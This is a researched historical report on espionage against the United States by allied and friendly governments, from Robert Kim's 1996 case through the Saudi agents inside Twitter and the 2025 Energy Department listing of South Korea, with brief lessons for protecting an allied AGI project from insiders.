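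Prosecutors have rarely used the foreign-government offence, and most of the cases have concerned China, but the first indictment involved Japan. In May 2001 a grand jury in Ohio accused Takashi Okamoto, an Alzheimer's researcher at the Cleveland Clinic, of stealing genetic materials to benefit RIKEN, a government-funded Japanese institute that had hired him. A second scientist, who had stored some of the materials, admitted only to lying to the FBI. Okamoto had returned to Japan, and in 2004 the Tokyo High Court refused to extradite him because it was not persuaded that he had meant to benefit RIKEN.

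In the other notable case, Elliot Doxer, who worked in the finance department of Akamai, a Massachusetts internet company, wrote to the Israeli consulate in Boston in 2006 offering confidential information. An FBI agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer then collected customer lists and contracts from him. Doxer pleaded guilty to economic espionage in 2011 and received six months in prison. Prosecutors did not accuse Israel of any offence and acknowledged its government's cooperation.

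Prosecutors have had more success against companies from allied countries. In 2015 Kolon Industries, a South Korean manufacturer, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal DuPont's secrets for making Kevlar, a fibre used in body armour, and agreed to pay $360 million in fines and restitution. But prosecutors do not appear to have won a conviction under the Economic Espionage Act's foreign-government offence for an operation directed by an allied intelligence service. The Act applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if somebody commits part of the crime in the United States. It would probably still not cover a Frenchman who gave the DGSE his employer's secrets in Nice.

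## Robert Kim and other insiders who served friendly governments, 1993 to 2009

In September 1996, while Congress was finishing the Economic Espionage Act, the FBI arrested Robert Kim, a Navy employee, for passing military secrets to South Korea. Kim worked at the Office of Naval Intelligence in Suitland, Maryland, which had also employed Jonathan Pollard. South Korea was a treaty ally, and tens of thousands of American troops were stationed there to defend it.

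Kim was born in Seoul, moved to the United States in 1966 and became a citizen in 1974. He began working for the Navy as a civilian in 1978. From 1979 he held a top secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, a category that includes reports based on intercepted communications. His job was to support a computer system that tracked ships around the world. But he also had access to highly classified documents from other intelligence agencies, according to the Defense Human Resources Activity (DHRA), a Pentagon agency that has published summaries of American spy cases. Compartmentation should have prevented that, because a specialist in ship tracking had little need for political reports about Korea.

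### The offer to Captain Baek

Ruder (2025), a former counterintelligence analyst for the Navy, traces the case to November 1995 in *Treasonous Tides*, a history of spying against the Navy. That month, Kim's office assigned him to translate at a meeting where the United States and South Korea exchanged information. There he met Captain Baek Dong-il, the naval attaché at the South Korean embassy. Ruder writes that Baek was frustrated by the pace of American sharing and recruited Kim.

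The FBI's evidence suggests that Kim took the initiative. Agents found a letter on his work computer, dated 24 January 1996, offering his services to Baek and another South Korean official. Both accounts may be partly right, since Baek could have complained to Kim, who sympathized and then volunteered. Either way, the two men met because their governments were sharing intelligence legally.

On 20 March Kim met Baek and three other South Korean officials at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia, and the FBI secretly filmed them. *Korean Spy Case Takes More Serious Turn* (Johnston 1996), in the New York Times, described the 27-page transcript that prosecutors later released. Two of the South Koreans appeared to have flown in to help recruit Kim and assess the information he had supplied. They asked him about a classified command system that linked ships to satellites, which they knew about but feared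 the United States might not fully share. Kim said he expected to retire soon and wanted help finding a job, perhaps with a South Korean agency that fought drug trafficking. He offered to meet such agencies, learn what they wanted to know, and collect it before he left the Navy.

Kim was an amateur, but the South Koreans were not. An American official told Johnston that experienced military intelligence officers had handled him.

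### How the FBI caught him

Kim regularly searched the naval intelligence computer system for reports on military, political and intelligence matters in Asia and the Pacific. According to an FBI affidavit described by The Virginian-Pilot (1996), he copied the reports, deleted their classification markings, printed them in his office, and mailed or handed them to Baek in manila envelopes. Without the markings, a guard or colleague who glanced at the pages might not have realised they were secret. The originals stayed on the computer, so no documents went missing. Pollard, by contrast, had needed suitcases and a courier card, and someone had to copy and return the originals he took.

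The FBI searched Kim's computer on 5 May 1996 and found his letter. Five days later, agents monitoring his telephone heard Baek confirm he had received "it", apparently a packet of documents. They also read Kim's mail and hid a video camera in his office, which recorded him copying and printing classified files. DHRA reports that investigators intercepted more than 40 documents in the mail, but does not say whether they stopped the envelopes or copied the contents and sent them on.

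What first drew attention to Kim is unclear. DHRA says that naval investigators began watching him after learning of his contact with Baek. In the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Analyst Charged With Passing Secrets to S. Korea*, officials said the surveillance began in May and would not say what had prompted the search of his computer. But the FBI had already filmed the hotel meeting in March, so it may have been following the South Korean officers before it took an interest in Kim. If so, it found him by watching an ally's diplomats, which American counterintelligence had been slow to do in Pollard's time.

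Kim and Baek made the work easier. They often talked by phone and played golf together, and Kim suggested handing over documents at the church where he was an elder.

Agents planned to arrest Kim near his home on the morning of 25 September, but news of the case began to leak inside the government, so they moved the arrest to the evening before. Kim was at a South Korean Armed Forces Day reception at Fort Myer, an Army base near Washington. The agents had him paged and handcuffed him when he came out with Baek. Baek had diplomatic immunity, and his government quickly recalled him.

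### Fifty documents or seven?

The day after Kim's arrest, prosecutors charged him under American espionage law with gathering or passing on defence information without permission, which carried a maximum sentence of ten years. A week later they said they would bring the more serious charge of delivering defence information to a foreign government, which is what lawyers usually mean by espionage and can lead to life in prison. Judge Leonie Brinkema denied Kim bail, calling the evidence against him "overwhelming".

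On 7 May 1997 Kim pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy. Most accounts, including DHRA's, call the offence conspiracy to commit espionage. Masters (1997), in the Washington Post's *Va. Man Sentenced to 9 Years in Spy Case*, describes it as conspiring to gather national defence information. Her description fits better, because the count carried a maximum of ten years. Kim spied in the ordinary sense of the word, but he was convicted of the lesser offence.

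The number of documents varies widely:

| Source of the figure | Documents |
|---|---|
| Report of the charges at Kim's arrest | More than 50 |
| Officials speaking a week later | Nearly 50 |
| DHRA's count of documents intercepted in the mail | More than 40 |
| Report of the plea agreement | 7 |

Investigators thought Kim had passed about 50 documents. His plea covered seven, which he gave or tried to give to Baek, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Analyst Admits Spying for S. Korea in Plea Bargain*. Prosecutors in spy cases often rely on a few documents, partly because they may have to discuss each one in court. The plea is therefore poor evidence that he passed only seven, although no court tested the larger figure.

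Kim admitted at his plea hearing that he had passed secret Pentagon and State Department papers, including reports on North Korea, South Korea and China, and descriptions of the ship-tracking system, according to the Deseret News. DHRA says he also passed American assessments of South Korean government officials.

Some of this information would have helped South Korea defend itself against the North. Six days before Kim's arrest, a North Korean submarine had run aground on the South's coast and landed armed men. But the assessments of South Korean officials would only have shown Seoul what Washington privately thought of them. The United States had struck a nuclear agreement with the North in 1994, and Johnston reported that South Koreans feared it was withholding intelligence from them or dealing secretly with the North. Roy Godson, an intelligence scholar at Georgetown University, told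 the Los Angeles Times that Seoul would want to know under what conditions the Americans would fight. A country that depends on an ally for its defence has a strong reason to spy on that ally's intentions.

The damage from Kim's spying was probably modest. An unnamed Pentagon official told reporters that the case was serious but would not endanger the nation. Ruder calls it strategically insignificant and says the Navy might eventually have given South Korea the information anyway. However, he judges each case by whether an enemy gained an unexpected military advantage, and by that test spying for an ally will nearly always seem insignificant. The test leaves out Washington's loss of control over what Seoul knew, the kind of harm Caspar Weinberger had stressed in the Pollard case.

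### Patriot or businessman?

Kim said he had only wanted to help the country of his birth. Prosecutors found no evidence that South Korea had paid him, and Justice Department officials gave this as their reason for accepting the plea bargain. At the sentencing on 11 July 1997, however, they gave a different account of his motive.

Assistant U.S. Attorney Robert Chesnut said that FBI wiretaps had recorded Kim and his brother, Young Gon Kim, discussing a plan to develop and sell a multimillion-dollar computer system for tracking ships. Kim knew from his job that South Korea was negotiating to buy such a system from the American government. The brothers allegedly meant to redevelop the American system and sell it themselves. Chesnut pointed out that Kim was close to retirement and heavily in debt. Kim owed about $100,000 on credit cards and had a third mortgage on his house.

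Kim's lawyers replied that his brother's company, COSCO, made ball bearings for South Korean tanks and did not make military computers. They described Kim as politically naive and said Baek had manipulated him. Brinkema rejected this and told Kim he had known what he was doing. She sentenced him to nine years, one less than the maximum, whereas Pollard had received life.

The wiretaps are good evidence that the brothers discussed a business, but no public evidence shows that they built or sold anything. Kim's request for a job is stronger evidence of self-interest, because he made it on film two months after offering his services. He could have wanted both to help South Korea and to retire there comfortably. A friendly government is better placed than a hostile one to reward an insider years later with a legal job, which would not appear on a bank statement while the insider still has access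 to secrets. An allied AI company could make a similar offer to an American engineer.

### South Korea's response

South Korea's ambassador declined to comment until an investigation at home was complete. American officials thought he might not have known what his attachés were doing, since they reported directly to their commanders. One official told Johnston there was no evidence that the effort extended beyond the South Korean navy. Masters reported after the sentencing that South Korean officials had never publicly said whether senior officials had approved the effort.

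The wiretaps suggest that some of Baek's superiors at least knew about it, because he told Kim that headquarters had sent him "many cables of praise". Baek, like Pollard's handler Joseph Yagur, had good reason to flatter his source. But visiting officers were also at the hotel, so he probably wasn't acting alone.

The US government did not let the case strain the alliance for long. The State Department summoned senior South Korean diplomats to protest, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher said he was very disturbed. The White House spokesman, Mike McCurry, said relations could endure "any alleged wrongdoing by an individual". He thus put the blame on Kim, although South Korean naval officers had met and encouraged him. Both governments wanted to avoid a quarrel that North Korea could exploit.

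The South Korean public later embraced Kim. He left prison in 2004 after about seven years, and that June the Los Angeles Times reported that bitter South Koreans were rallying behind him. When his probation ended in October 2005 he was free to travel, and he flew to South Korea the following month. Voice of America (VOA), the American government's international broadcaster, described a hero's welcome from scores of reporters and supporters at Incheon airport. He planned to meet Kim Dae-jung, who had been president during much of Robert Kim's imprisonment, and to hold a signing for his autobiography. Although the popular welcome was not an official admission, a Korean-American considering a similar offer would have seen that many people in South Korea admired what Kim had done.

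### Steven Lalas and Greece

Several other Americans gave secrets to friendly governments, or to people connected with them, during these years. Prosecutors charged few of them under the more serious espionage provision.

| Insider and year of plea | Where the material went | Offence admitted | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Lalas, 1993 | Greece | Conspiracy to commit espionage | 14 years |
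| Phillip Seldon, 1996 | A Salvadoran air force officer | Passing classified documents | 2 years |
| Lawrence Franklin, 2005 | Two pro-Israel lobbyists and an Israeli diplomat | Conspiring to disclose defence and classified information; keeping defence documents | 12 years and 7 months, later reduced to 10 months outside prison |
| Donald Keyser, 2005 | No court found that secrets reached Taiwan | Removing classified documents; false statements | 1 year and 1 day |
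| Leandro Aragoncillo, 2006 | Philippine politicians | Transmitting defence information, conspiring to do so, and two lesser offences | 10 years |
| Gregg Bergersen, 2008 | China, though he thought it was Taiwan | Conspiring to disclose defence information | 4 years and 9 months |

Lalas was a State Department communications officer at the American embassy in Athens. The Los Angeles Times' *Embassy Officer Said to Admit to Spying* (1993) reported that, according to an FBI affidavit, he had admitted selling 240 classified documents to a Greek military officer. They included an American assessment of Greece's intentions towards the former Yugoslavia, then at war. His lawyer denied the allegation, but Lalas pleaded guilty the following month.

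According to TIME, a Greek diplomat posted in Washington exposed Lalas by letting slip that he knew the contents of a classified American cable. A hidden camera at the American embassy in Athens later recorded Lalas stuffing documents into his pockets. The State Department called him home, and FBI agents arrested him in Virginia on 3 May 1993.

Lalas first claimed that a Greek officer had recruited him in 1991 and that he had feared for his relatives in Greece if he refused. Investigators concluded that he had begun in 1977, while in the U.S. Army, and estimated that he had turned over as many as 700 documents since then (Miller, 1993, *A 14 Year Sentence for Selling Secrets*, Washington Post). The prosecutor called his motive greed, though he was paid only about $24,000 for the 240 documents of his last two years, or roughly $100 each.

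Some of the papers identified CIA officers. This was especially dangerous in Athens, where the terrorist group 17 November had murdered the CIA's station chief in 1975. There is no public evidence that any names reached the group, but the United States had no control over who read them once Greece had them. Lalas had spied for about sixteen years, through several postings and their security checks, and might have continued longer without the diplomat's slip.

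### Officers who shared too freely

Michael Schwartz does not appear in the table because he was never tried or convicted. He was a Navy officer assigned to the American mission in Riyadh that trained Saudi forces. In 1992 he began giving members of the Saudi navy secret documents on computer diskettes. In 1994 another American officer noticed that the Saudis had classified material that had not been approved for release to them. According to Ruder, the Saudis had neither requested nor paid for it, and officials suggested that Schwartz had only been trying to be friendly and cooperative.

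The Navy charged Schwartz with espionage under military law, then agreed not to prosecute him if he accepted an other-than-honourable discharge and gave up his retirement benefits. Ruder thinks the deal suggests that the evidence was weak. He also notes speculation that Washington wanted to protect its relationship with Saudi Arabia, which had hosted American forces during the 1991 Gulf War.

In a similar case, Army captain Phillip Seldon gave three packets of documents to a Salvadoran air force officer in 1992 and 1993, while advising El Salvador's forces on intelligence. None of the documents was reportedly classified above the secret level. Seldon said he had believed that the officer held the right clearance. When he applied to join the CIA, he admitted in a polygraph examination that he had passed on the documents.

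Schwartz and Seldon gave documents to people they worked beside every day. Someone in such a post can easily start treating a foreign colleague as a teammate, and secrets can leak without an intelligence officer recruiting anyone. An allied AGI project would put many more people in that position. Its security officers would have to tell American staff exactly what they may share with each partner, and check what they actually shared.

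### Lawrence Franklin and the AIPAC case

Lawrence Franklin was an Iran analyst in the office of the defence secretary and a colonel in the Air Force Reserve. He thought American policy towards Iran was too soft and wanted the White House to hear his views. In 2003 he began meeting Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group. He told them about a draft policy on Iran and about possible attacks on American forces in Iraq. He also hoped Rosen would help him get a job on the staff of the National Security Council. Separately, he discussed classified information with Naor Gilon, a political officer at the Israeli embassy.

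The FBI was already watching the lobbyists. After agents confronted Franklin in 2004, he agreed to help them. That July he gave Weissman a false story, prepared by the FBI, that Iranian agents planned to kidnap and kill Israelis in northern Iraq. According to the indictment, Rosen and Weissman passed it to Gilon and to a Washington Post reporter.

In October 2005 Franklin pleaded guilty to two conspiracy charges and to keeping defence documents at his home in West Virginia. He told the court that Gilon had given him far more information than he had given Gilon. Judge T. S. Ellis sentenced him to more than twelve years, but let him remain free while he cooperated in the case against the lobbyists. In June 2009 Ellis reduced the sentence to ten months' confinement outside prison and 100 hours of community service.

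Rosen and Weissman were harder to prosecute because they had never held government jobs that bound them to protect the information, and they had stolen no documents. Their lawyers argued that lobbyists and reporters in Washington trade this kind of information every day, and that officials used AIPAC to send messages to Israel and to one another. Ellis allowed the prosecution to proceed in 2006, but held that the government had to prove that the two men knew disclosure could harm the United States or help a foreign nation, and that they knew it was illegal. He also allowed the defence to call senior officials, including Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, to testify about how they used AIPAC.

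Prosecutors dropped the case against Rosen and Weissman on 1 May 2009, so the charges were never proven. They cited the judge's demanding standard of proof and the classified information that a trial would reveal. AIPAC had fired both men in 2005.

Israel denied spying on the United States and said it had stopped such operations there after the Pollard affair. American prosecutors charged no Israeli. Gilon returned home in 2005 and later became an ambassador. No public evidence shows that Gilon paid Franklin or directed him as a handler would. Israel still gained access to secret American deliberations about Iran, which mattered greatly to its security. A partner in an AGI project might similarly learn of disputes in Washington from an official on the losing side who wanted outside support.

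### Donald Keyser, Gregg Bergersen and Taiwan

Taiwan has not had a defence treaty with the United States since 1980, but it buys American weapons and depends on American support against China. Donald Keyser, a China specialist, was the second-ranking official in the State Department's East Asia bureau. He formed a relationship with Isabelle Cheng, a Taiwanese intelligence officer who worked at Taiwan's unofficial embassy in Washington. In 2003 he visited her in Taiwan and hid the trip from his department.

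FBI agents watched Keyser meet Cheng and her superior at Washington-area restaurants in 2004, and once saw him hand over papers. They later found more than 3,600 classified documents, paper and electronic, at his home. He pleaded guilty in December 2005, admitting that he had removed classified documents and made false statements about the relationship and the trip. The following year prosecutors tried to cancel the plea agreement, saying he had not cooperated. A judge sentenced him in January 2007 and fined him $25,000.

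Prosecutors never charged Keyser with giving secrets to Taiwan. He denied doing so, and his lawyers pointed out that talking to Taiwanese officials was part of his work. Taiwan also denied spying and said its officers had been doing their normal jobs. The case is good evidence that a friendly government's intelligence officer had grown close to a senior American official who lied about it, but weaker evidence that she obtained secrets. Keyser's access and concealment should still have worried his department, even if Cheng never asked him for anything.

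Gregg Bergersen meant to help Taiwan but helped China instead. He worked on foreign military sales, first for the Navy and, from 2005, for the Pentagon agency that manages them. While working on the sale of a secure military communications system to Taiwan, he met Tai Shen Kuo, an American businessman originally from Taiwan who was pursuing related contracts. Bergersen had gambling and alcohol problems, according to Ruder. Kuo gave him cash and the prospect of a lucrative job after retirement, and Bergersen gave Kuo information about American arms sales to Taiwan.

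Kuo told Bergersen that the material was for Taiwan's military but was sending it to a Chinese official, a technique intelligence officers call a false flag. Prosecutors accepted that Bergersen had not known about the Chinese connection. A person willing to break the rules for a friendly country is thus also vulnerable to an adversary who pretends to represent it. Someone claiming to represent an allied partner could exploit an American engineer in the same way.

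### Leandro Aragoncillo and the Philippine opposition

Leandro Aragoncillo was born in the Philippines, became an American citizen and served in the Marines. From 1999 to 2002 he worked on the vice president's security staff at the White House, first under Al Gore and then under Dick Cheney, with a top secret clearance. According to prosecutors, he began passing classified documents to associates of Joseph Estrada, the Philippine president, in late 2000.

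Protests and the loss of military support drove Estrada from office in January 2001, and Aragoncillo's contacts became part of the opposition to his successor, Gloria Macapagal Arroyo. The Philippines was a treaty ally throughout, but for most of the conspiracy the material went to people who wanted to remove its government. American reports on Arroyo and the stability of her government were useful to her rivals because they showed how much support she could expect from Washington.

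Aragoncillo seems to have acted mainly out of attachment to his native country and to Estrada's circle. He had already spied from inside the White House when he left the Marines and joined the FBI in 2004 as an intelligence analyst in New Jersey. He resumed passing secrets early the next year. The bureau caught him after he tried to help Michael Ray Aquino, a former Philippine police official living in New York, whom immigration officers had arrested for overstaying his visa. The inquiry made officials curious, so they checked his computer searches. They found that he had been looking up Philippine matters unrelated to his job and had printed or downloaded about a hundred classified documents.

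The FBI arrested both men in September 2005. Estrada and Senator Panfilo Lacson, another opposition politician, acknowledged receiving information but denied wrongdoing, and American prosecutors did not charge them. Aquino pleaded guilty to holding classified documents without permission.

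## Interception, recruitment and threat ratings, 2013 to 2026

Robert Kim and Leandro Aragoncillo were insiders who copied secrets their employers trusted them to see, but governments also take one another's secrets by intercepting calls and messages. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents that showed the public how much of this went on between friendly governments. Most of the documents about allies described American spying on them, but a few described allied spying on the United States.

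### What the Snowden documents revealed about allies

That month, the Guardian reported on an NSA list of 38 target embassies and missions, including those of France, Italy, Greece, Japan and South Korea. In October, Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had listed the mobile phone of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, as a target since 2002, before she took office. The White House answered that it was not monitoring her phone and would not do so in future, but did not say whether it had done so in the past. Merkel responded that spying on friends is never acceptable (DW, *Is Israel spying on US?*, 2026). German prosecutors opened an investigation in 2014 and closed it a year later because they did not think they could prove the surveillance in court.

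In 2015 WikiLeaks, which did not name its source, published NSA reports on the conversations of three French presidents, Jacques Chirac, Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande. One report covered Hollande's private plans to discuss a possible Greek exit from the euro. WikiLeaks also released what it said were American instructions to collect information on French export contracts worth more than $200 million. If authentic, the instructions are hard to reconcile with what American officials said in the 1990s, that their economic intelligence was mostly about bribery and unfair practices. The instructions do not show that any American company received the information.

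In a January 2014 speech, President Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close friends and allies unless there was a compelling national security purpose. He also said that American agencies would keep gathering information about the intentions of other governments. The promise therefore covered a few dozen people at most, and the US government decided when the exception applied.

The documents about Israel are the most useful evidence of how American officials privately viewed an ally. In August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of that year's secret $52.6 billion intelligence budget, which listed China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Israel as the priority targets of American counterintelligence. The CIA had urged officials to make Israel such a priority after Pollard's arrest. The budget papers did not describe what Israel had done to remain one.

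In September the Guardian published a memorandum, drafted in about 2009, under which the NSA gave its Israeli counterpart raw intercepts, including some that contained Americans' communications. Israel agreed to destroy any message to or from an American official as soon as it recognised it, but the memorandum was not legally binding. In another of the documents, a senior NSA official called the Israelis extremely good partners but complained that they targeted the United States to learn its positions on the Middle East. The official also cited a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment by American intelligence agencies, that ranked Israel as the third most aggressive intelligence service working against the United States. The NSA therefore shared the intercepts despite knowing of this ranking, presumably because it valued what it received in return.

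### German interception of American officials

In August 2014, German newspapers and broadcasters reported that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had recorded a telephone call by Hillary Clinton when she was secretary of state. Der Spiegel reported that the BND had also recorded a call by her successor, John Kerry, in 2013. Unnamed German officials said the BND had picked up both calls by accident while monitoring communications in and around the Middle East.

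An accident is plausible for two calls, but much harder to believe for the list that Der Spiegel described in 2017. It contained about 4,000 search terms that the BND had used between 1998 and 2006, including telephone numbers and email addresses at the White House, the State Department, the Treasury, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. An agency that searches for a person's telephone number means to collect that person's calls. The BND did not comment on the list, which is known only through press reports, but DW treats it as established that the service spied on allied governments for decades.

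According to the 2014 reports, the Americans already knew about the Clinton recording because the CIA had an insider at the BND. Markus R., a clerk there, had sold the CIA about 200 documents for at least €80,000. German investigators caught him only after he also offered material to Russia. In July 2014 Germany told the CIA's station chief to leave the country, and in 2016 a Munich court sentenced the clerk to eight years in prison.

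### Israel and the Iran talks of 2014 and 2015

In March 2015 the United States, Iran and five other powers were negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Israel's government regarded the programme as a threat to the country's existence but had no seat at the talks. That month the Wall Street Journal, citing current and former American officials, reported that Israel had collected information on the talks by eavesdropping and from informants, confidential American briefings and diplomats in Europe.

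The Journal's sources objected less to the spying than to how Israel used it. They said Israel had passed details to members of Congress to turn them against the agreement. John Boehner, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said he was not aware of receiving any such information. Israel did not need to spy to lobby Congress, and it lobbied openly when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu addressed both chambers that month. But a government that knows the other side's latest offer can lobby more precisely. Similarly, a partner in an AGI project that disliked Washington's plans for using the system could use what it had learned inside the project to lobby against them.

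Netanyahu's office called the allegations false and said that Israel did not spy on the United States. Other Israeli officials said that Israel had learned the American positions by watching the Iranians, who were receiving the proposals, and from European governments in the talks. This could explain much of what Israel knew. American officials rejected this explanation, at least in part, because their agencies had intercepted messages between Israeli officials containing details that the Americans thought could only have come from the closed sessions. That evidence has never become public.

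It also meant that the United States had been spying on Israel. In December 2015 the Journal reported that the White House had kept Netanyahu under surveillance after Obama's promise because it considered the Iran talks a sufficient reason. The NSA had also collected some of his officials' conversations with American legislators.

In June 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that it had found an advanced spying program on its own network and, after looking for other victims, at hotels that had hosted the talks. Kaspersky did not name a culprit. The program was descended from an earlier one, Duqu, that many researchers attributed to Israel. Israel's deputy foreign minister said there was no basis for blaming her country. Code can link two operations to the same developers but rarely proves whom they worked for, so the finding supports the Journal's account without confirming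 it.

In 2019, Politico reported, citing three former American officials, that Israel had most likely planted devices near the White House that imitate mobile phone masts to capture calls. The officials thought the targets were President Trump and the people around him. Netanyahu called the report a lie, and Trump said he did not believe it.

### Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter

The best evidence from these years comes from the trial of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted in August 2022 of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia has no alliance treaty with the United States, as Japan and South Korea do, but it buys American weapons, has hosted American forces and was a close security partner throughout the period. In an earlier case, the Navy charged one of its officers, Michael Schwartz, in the 1990s with giving documents to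 the Saudi navy, though he never stood trial. Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) overlooks that case when it repeats the Associated Press's statement that Abouammo's was the first American spying case connected with the kingdom.

Abouammo, who held American and Lebanese citizenship, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. According to Collins (2026) in SCOTUSblog, he worked there from 2013 to 2015 and could use a tool that retrieved users' private identifying data. His contact was Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, who later became Saudi Arabia's crown prince and effective ruler.

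The contact began with ordinary business. According to the appeals court's opinion, excerpted by Reason (2024), a foundation connected with the prince asked Twitter for help verifying accounts, the process that confirms a public figure's identity. A foundation employee also contacted Abouammo to report an account impersonating the prince, and handling such complaints was part of Abouammo's job. Binasaker thus had a legitimate reason to know which Twitter employee could look up the person behind an account, and to ask him to do it.

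In December 2014 the two met at a Twitter event in London, where Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch that Abouammo later offered for sale at $42,000. They discussed a widely followed Twitter account that criticised the Saudi royal family. According to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*, Abouammo returned to work and repeatedly looked up private information on several accounts, at least one of them belonging to an influential critic of the Saudi government. In February 2015 he travelled to Lebanon, where somebody opened a bank account in his father's name. The Saudi official sent $100,000 to the bank account, and Abouammo moved the money to the United States in small transfers with false descriptions. After Abouammo left Twitter, the official sent another $100,000 and apologised for the delay. Abouammo replied by asking whether the official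 wanted anything more from the company.

The second recruit, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly took far more. He was a Saudi citizen and an engineer who helped keep Twitter's website running. In the criminal complaint, an FBI agent alleged that an intermediary took him to meet Binasaker in Washington in May 2015. Within a week of returning to San Francisco he began looking up users, and by November he had accessed the data of more than 6,000 accounts. The data available to him included email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and IP addresses, which a government could use to identify and roughly locate an anonymous critic. Saudi police had already sent Twitter emergency requests for data on at least 33 of these accounts.

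Twitter gave Alzabarah, an engineer, access to user data that his job did not require. The same failure of compartmentation gave Kim, a specialist in ship tracking, access to political reports about Korea. Managers confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, took his laptop and sent him home. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Prosecutors charged him and the alleged intermediary in 2019, but neither has faced trial, so the charges remain unproven.

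Abouammo was still in the United States. When FBI agents came to his home in Seattle in October 2018, he lied to them and gave them a false invoice for one of the payments. The jury found him guilty on six counts, including conspiracy, wire fraud, money laundering and falsifying the invoice, and acquitted him on five others. In December 2022, the Justice Department announced his sentence in *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*.

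In December 2024 an appeals court upheld Abouammo's convictions but ordered a new sentencing, because the trial judge had used an outdated method to calculate the victims' loss (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*, 2024). The Supreme Court, which was not asked whether he had been a Saudi agent, ruled unanimously on 11 June 2026 that prosecutors should have brought the invoice charge in Seattle, where he made the document, and not in California. It returned the case to the appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026).

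Prosecutors relied on a law against Abouammo that makes it a crime to act in the United States as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general. They did not use the Espionage Act because a company's customer records are not defence information. The foreign-agent law applies whatever kind of information is taken, so it would also cover an employee who gave an ally's officials an AI company's training methods or its users' conversations. Those conversations would interest a government that wanted to know what its critics were asking and planning.

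### American veterans working for the Emirates

A friendly government can also hire people who have left American service. Reuters reported in January 2019 that the United Arab Emirates, which hosts American forces, had employed more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives in a hacking programme called Project Raven. They had helped the Emirates break into the phones and computers of foreign governments, militants and human rights activists. Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst in the programme, told Reuters that she left after finding Americans among the targets. An Emirati minister, Anwar Gargash, acknowledged that his country had such capabilities but denied that it targeted Americans or friendly countries.

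In September 2021 three of the veterans admitted responsibility for breaking American laws on exporting military services and on computer fraud. They agreed to pay about $1.7 million and give up any future security clearance, and in return prosecutors agreed to postpone and eventually drop the charges. According to the court papers, they first worked in the Emirates for an American company with a government licence, then moved to an Emirati firm that paid much more but had no licence. Officials had warned them that they needed one.

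None of the three had to steal a file, because the Emirates wanted the skills they had acquired in American service. The law applied to these men only because the American government already controlled the export of the service they were selling.

### Sue Mi Terry and the Energy Department's list

South Korea, which had received Kim's documents in 1996, came under suspicion again on 16 July 2024, when American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Sue Mi Terry, a prominent commentator on Korea. She was born in Seoul and raised in the United States, and had worked as a CIA analyst and on the National Security Council staff before moving to research institutes in Washington.

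The indictment alleged that Terry worked for South Korea's National Intelligence Service from 2013 to 2023, after leaving the American government. Its officers, working under diplomatic cover, allegedly gave her two designer handbags, a coat costing $2,845, expensive dinners and at least $37,000 for the research programme she ran. In return, prosecutors said, she wrote articles that reflected South Korean priorities, arranged meetings with American officials and passed on information. The most serious allegation was that in June 2022, immediately after a private briefing on Korea by Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, Terry got into her handler's car and let him photograph her notes.

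Terry denied the charges. Her lawyer said they distorted the work of an independent scholar who had often criticised the South Korean government. Prosecutors charged her with failing to register as a foreign agent and with conspiring to do so. Neither is an espionage offence, and prosecutors did not accuse her of passing on classified documents. Think-tank experts regularly meet diplomats, accept their hospitality and repeat what they hear. The allegation about the notes, if true, is hard to explain as ordinary scholarship, but much of the rest of the indictment could describe a well-connected expert who should have registered.

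In Seoul, an official in President Yoon Suk Yeol's office blamed the affair on the previous government, which he said had replaced experienced officers with amateurs. But the indictment dates some of the alleged meetings, including the one after Blinken's briefing, to Yoon's time in office. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the registration law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Terry had not yet been tried, and the new policy gave her lawyers another argument for dropping the charges.

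In January 2025 the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons and do much other advanced research, added South Korea to its list of "sensitive and other designated countries". The list also includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though the department put South Korea in the lowest category. Israel, Taiwan and India were already on it. The designation requires laboratories to review visits by the country's citizens and joint projects with them in advance, but it does not forbid cooperation.

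The South Korean government learned of the listing only when the country's newspapers reported it in March. Its foreign ministry said Washington had acted because of security problems at one of the department's laboratories, not policy disagreements. Joseph Yun, the acting American ambassador, said some South Korean visitors had mishandled sensitive information, but that the listing was "not a big deal". Many reports connected the listing with a case that the department's inspector general described in a summary for the six months to March 2024. A contractor's employee at the Idaho National Laboratory had tried to board a flight to South Korea with reactor design software he could not legally export, and investigators found that he had been in contact with a foreign government. The summary did not name that government, and the department did not publicly confirm the connection.

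The designation took effect on 15 April 2025, after talks between the two governments failed to prevent it. South Korean officials said they would keep seeking its removal, which could take time. The department had listed South Korea once before, in the 1980s, and did not remove it until 1994.

Laboratories in the department's network also host many South Korean researchers legitimately. Yun counted more than 2,000 in the year before the listing. For an AGI project, the reviews are a milder alternative to excluding an ally. They could catch a visitor with no reason to see a particular project, but they would do little to stop an American employee from carrying information out in a suitcase, which is apparently what happened in Idaho.

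### A friendly government that reported the offer

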